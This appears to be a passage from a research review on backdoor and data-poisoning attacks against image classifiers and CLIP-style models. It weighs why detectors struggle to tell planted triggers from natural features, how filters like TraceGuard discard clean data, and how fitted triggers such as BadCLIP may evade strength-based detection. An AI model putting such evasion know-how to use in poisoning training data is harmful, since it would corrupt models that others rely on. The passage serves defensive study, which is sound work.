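*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that cases like this reflect a general limit. It claims that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. A feature here is anything an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square.

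Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. Methods in that field can guarantee good results when an adversary controls a small part of the data, but only under assumptions about the rest, for example that extreme values are about as rare as in a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so a defender can't say which rare patterns a clean dataset should contain.

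In one example supporting the claim, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other images as cats when they contained a hat. Cats in hats could easily appear in an honest dataset, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag them.

Another example involved no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball". Earlier research had found that deer antlers work similarly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. An attacker could exploit either feature without poisoning the training data.

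These examples make the claim plausible but do not prove it. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) provide formal support in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They treat backdoor detection as a statistical test and prove that no detector can be universal, or work without any knowledge of the adversary, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They add that detection can still succeed in specific settings.

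A detector has to assume something about the attack, and it fails when the assumption is wrong. Khaddaj and colleagues find such assumptions in all the defences they examine. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the model, and others assume that the trigger is small or that the poison does not help the model with clean examples.

Filters for image-text pairs also have trouble telling attacks from accidental correlations. A similarity filter can miss the patched bananas because their captions fit the images, and a density-based filter can flag the birthday cakes even though they are probably not an attack.

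### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let *g<sub>φ</sub>*(*k*) be the average output of a model on examples with feature *φ* after training on exactly *k* examples that have it. The output is the margin by which the model prefers an example's given label over the next best one. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

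$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

If the trigger appears in *p* training examples, the assumption compares it with every other feature *φ* that also appears in *p* examples:

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha p)\;\geq\;\delta+s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

The detector trains models on random parts of the dataset, each containing a fraction *α* of the data. The gap *δ* is positive.

The assumption relies on the attack working. A model trained without the poison should rarely assign the attacker's label to images with the trigger, and a model trained with it should usually do so. The output must therefore rise a long way from *g*(0) to *g*(*p*), so the trigger must be strong at some point in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

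Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset. They used these models to estimate how much each training example affects the prediction for every other example, then searched for groups of examples that strongly support one another.

In all eight attack settings tested, removing the highest-scoring examples, usually the top 10%, brought accuracy on images with the trigger to within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. In the first setting, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 19.90% to 85.06%. The removals also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

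The assumption failed in one setting, where 5% of the data was poisoned. Half of the poisoned examples were enough for the full effect, so adding one more changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. The estimated strengths separated poisoned examples from clean ones with an AUC of only 60.9%. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUC to 99.34%. A defender who does not know how much of the data is poisoned would have to try several training fractions.

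The method requires far too much compute to use on CLIP. Training one model on CC3M takes roughly 100 processor-hours, so training 100,000 models, each on half the data, would take about 5 million.

The eight settings used only artificial triggers, such as a black square. The assumption is less likely to hold for natural-looking triggers, such as one fitted to its target beforehand, as in BadCLIP. If an ordinary trigger has to raise the margin from −5 to 5 but a fitted one starts at 3, the fitted trigger needs a rise of only 2 instead of 10. With the same number of poisoned examples, its average strength is then a fifth as large.

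A trigger such as the word "flower" may also look weak because it occurs in clean data, so one more example with the word does little on average to strengthen the attacker's association.

Features that no attacker planted can also be strong. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding one picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed, whereas adding another picture with grass in it changes little. A detector that looks for the strongest feature might therefore delete the pictures of the rare breed and keep a weaker trigger. By their reasoning, this would not be a mistake, because the breed would make the better trigger, but a developer who wants the model to recognise the breed would consider it one.

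### What a filter removes when there is no poison

Li and colleagues measured how much data their filter, TraceGuard, discards from a dataset that contains no poison. They used captioned images from CC3M and from the training and validation sets of COCO, a collection of photographs with captions written by people. They also built a dataset with equal numbers of examples from each of these three sources and from CIRR, the image-retrieval dataset.

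| Source | Removed when filtered alone | Removed as part of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.0% | 41.4% |
| COCO training set | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| COCO validation set | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| CIRR | – | 25.8% |
| Whole mixture | – | 20.0% |

TraceGuard was about eight times as likely to remove a CC3M pair from the mixture as from CC3M alone. It ranks each pair against the rest of the dataset, and captions collected from the web may look odd beside COCO's plain descriptions. The removals reduced CC3M's share of the mixture from 25% to about 18% and raised the combined share of the two COCO sets from 50% to about 58%.

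A defender cannot tell from the amount removed whether there was an attack. TraceGuard discarded 5% of clean CC3M and 5% of the dataset poisoned with BadCLIP++. If 300 of the 100,000 pairs in the poisoned dataset were poisoned, as the catch rates suggest, about 94% of the removed pairs were clean, even though the filter caught all the poison.

Part of the problem is that TraceGuard removes pairs even when none of its candidate cuts separates suspicious pairs from the rest clearly enough. In that case, it uses the smallest candidate cut.

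Checking whether TraceGuard's features agree does not reliably separate honest pairs from poison either. In clean CC3M, the filter removed 43.46% of the pairs that ranked in the most suspicious tenth on at least three of the six features. Li and colleagues warn that removing an example does not prove that its contributor meant harm.

### What the model loses

Discarding unusual data may reduce average accuracy only slightly. When Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of CC3M pairs with the highest density scores, average zero-shot accuracy across seven test datasets changed by about one point or less in each of eight attack settings. Classifiers trained on the models' embeddings gave similar results in seven of the settings. In the eighth, which used three triggers with one target, their average accuracy fell from 57.3% to 54.2%, and their accuracy on pictures of food fell from 54.4% to 47.1%.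 Each comparison uses a single pair of models, so the drop could partly be due to chance.

However, averages barely reflect rare subjects. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features that help a model generalise appear in only a few training examples. A filter can delete all of these examples without visibly changing the average.

TraceGuard is particularly prone to this risk because it searches for shared phrases. Suppose a dataset of 20,000 pairs includes 200 photographs of a regional dance, all captioned with its name. If the name recurs often enough among the pairs that the filter first selects, the filter may remove every pair that contains it. The developer would lose only 1% of the data, but the model would learn nothing about the dance.

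The birthday cakes are easier to handle. The pictures are so similar that a developer could keep a few and delete the rest, reducing the repetition without removing the subject. This would not work for the dance, because each photograph may show something different.

### Does intent matter?

A defender could reply that it doesn't matter whether anyone planted a backdoor, because an attacker can exploit an accidental one too. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) take this position in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* and compare natural backdoors to ordinary software bugs, which are dangerous even though nobody intended them.

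Researchers examined 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 93.82% of the validation images to a single wrong class. In a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

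Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. They removed the ones they studied by retraining the models to resist them, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. This supports treating planted and accidental backdoors alike when the defender only wants the finished model to be safe.

The reply is weaker when the trigger is something the model should recognise. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean ImageNet model that classifies 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird, when a small patch is added. The patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak. A model that ignored these features would be harder to fool but worse at recognising juncos. Filtering out the data behind the association would also make the model worse at recognising them.

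Natural backdoors, which arise without an attack, are common enough to cause many false alarms. In one round of TrojAI, a US intelligence research agency's competition to find models with planted backdoors, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

Intent also affects what the defender should do next. Liu and colleagues argue that people can use a model with natural backdoors if they take care, but should not use one with a planted backdoor. The same reasoning applies to data. If someone planted the cake pictures, other data from the same source would be suspect, and the attacker might return with poison adapted to the filter. If the pictures are accidental duplicates, deleting the extra copies may be enough, and blaming the contributor would be unfair.

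A planted backdoor can also be limited to people with a secret key, whereas anyone might find and exploit a natural weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can build such a backdoor into a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. This requires control over training, which someone who only plants image-text pairs does not have.

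EX-RAY tries to separate planted triggers from natural ones in a finished model. It finds the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes two classes, such as hummingbirds and juncos, and compares it with the features that a suspected trigger activates. If the two sets largely overlap, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural. In tests on thousands of models, this removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms but increased the share of planted backdoors missed by up to 30%.

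But this test measures whether a trigger resembles its target, not whether someone planted it. A hat is not a feature of cats, so EX-RAY might classify the hat trigger as planted even if cats in hats had entered the dataset by chance. BadCLIP's trigger imitates its target, so EX-RAY might classify it as natural. Nobody appears to have tested either case.

Evidence of intent may lie outside the images and captions. A defender could check whether the 798 cake pictures came from one website, when they appeared, and whether the site's domain had recently changed owners. None of the similarity-based detectors uses this information.
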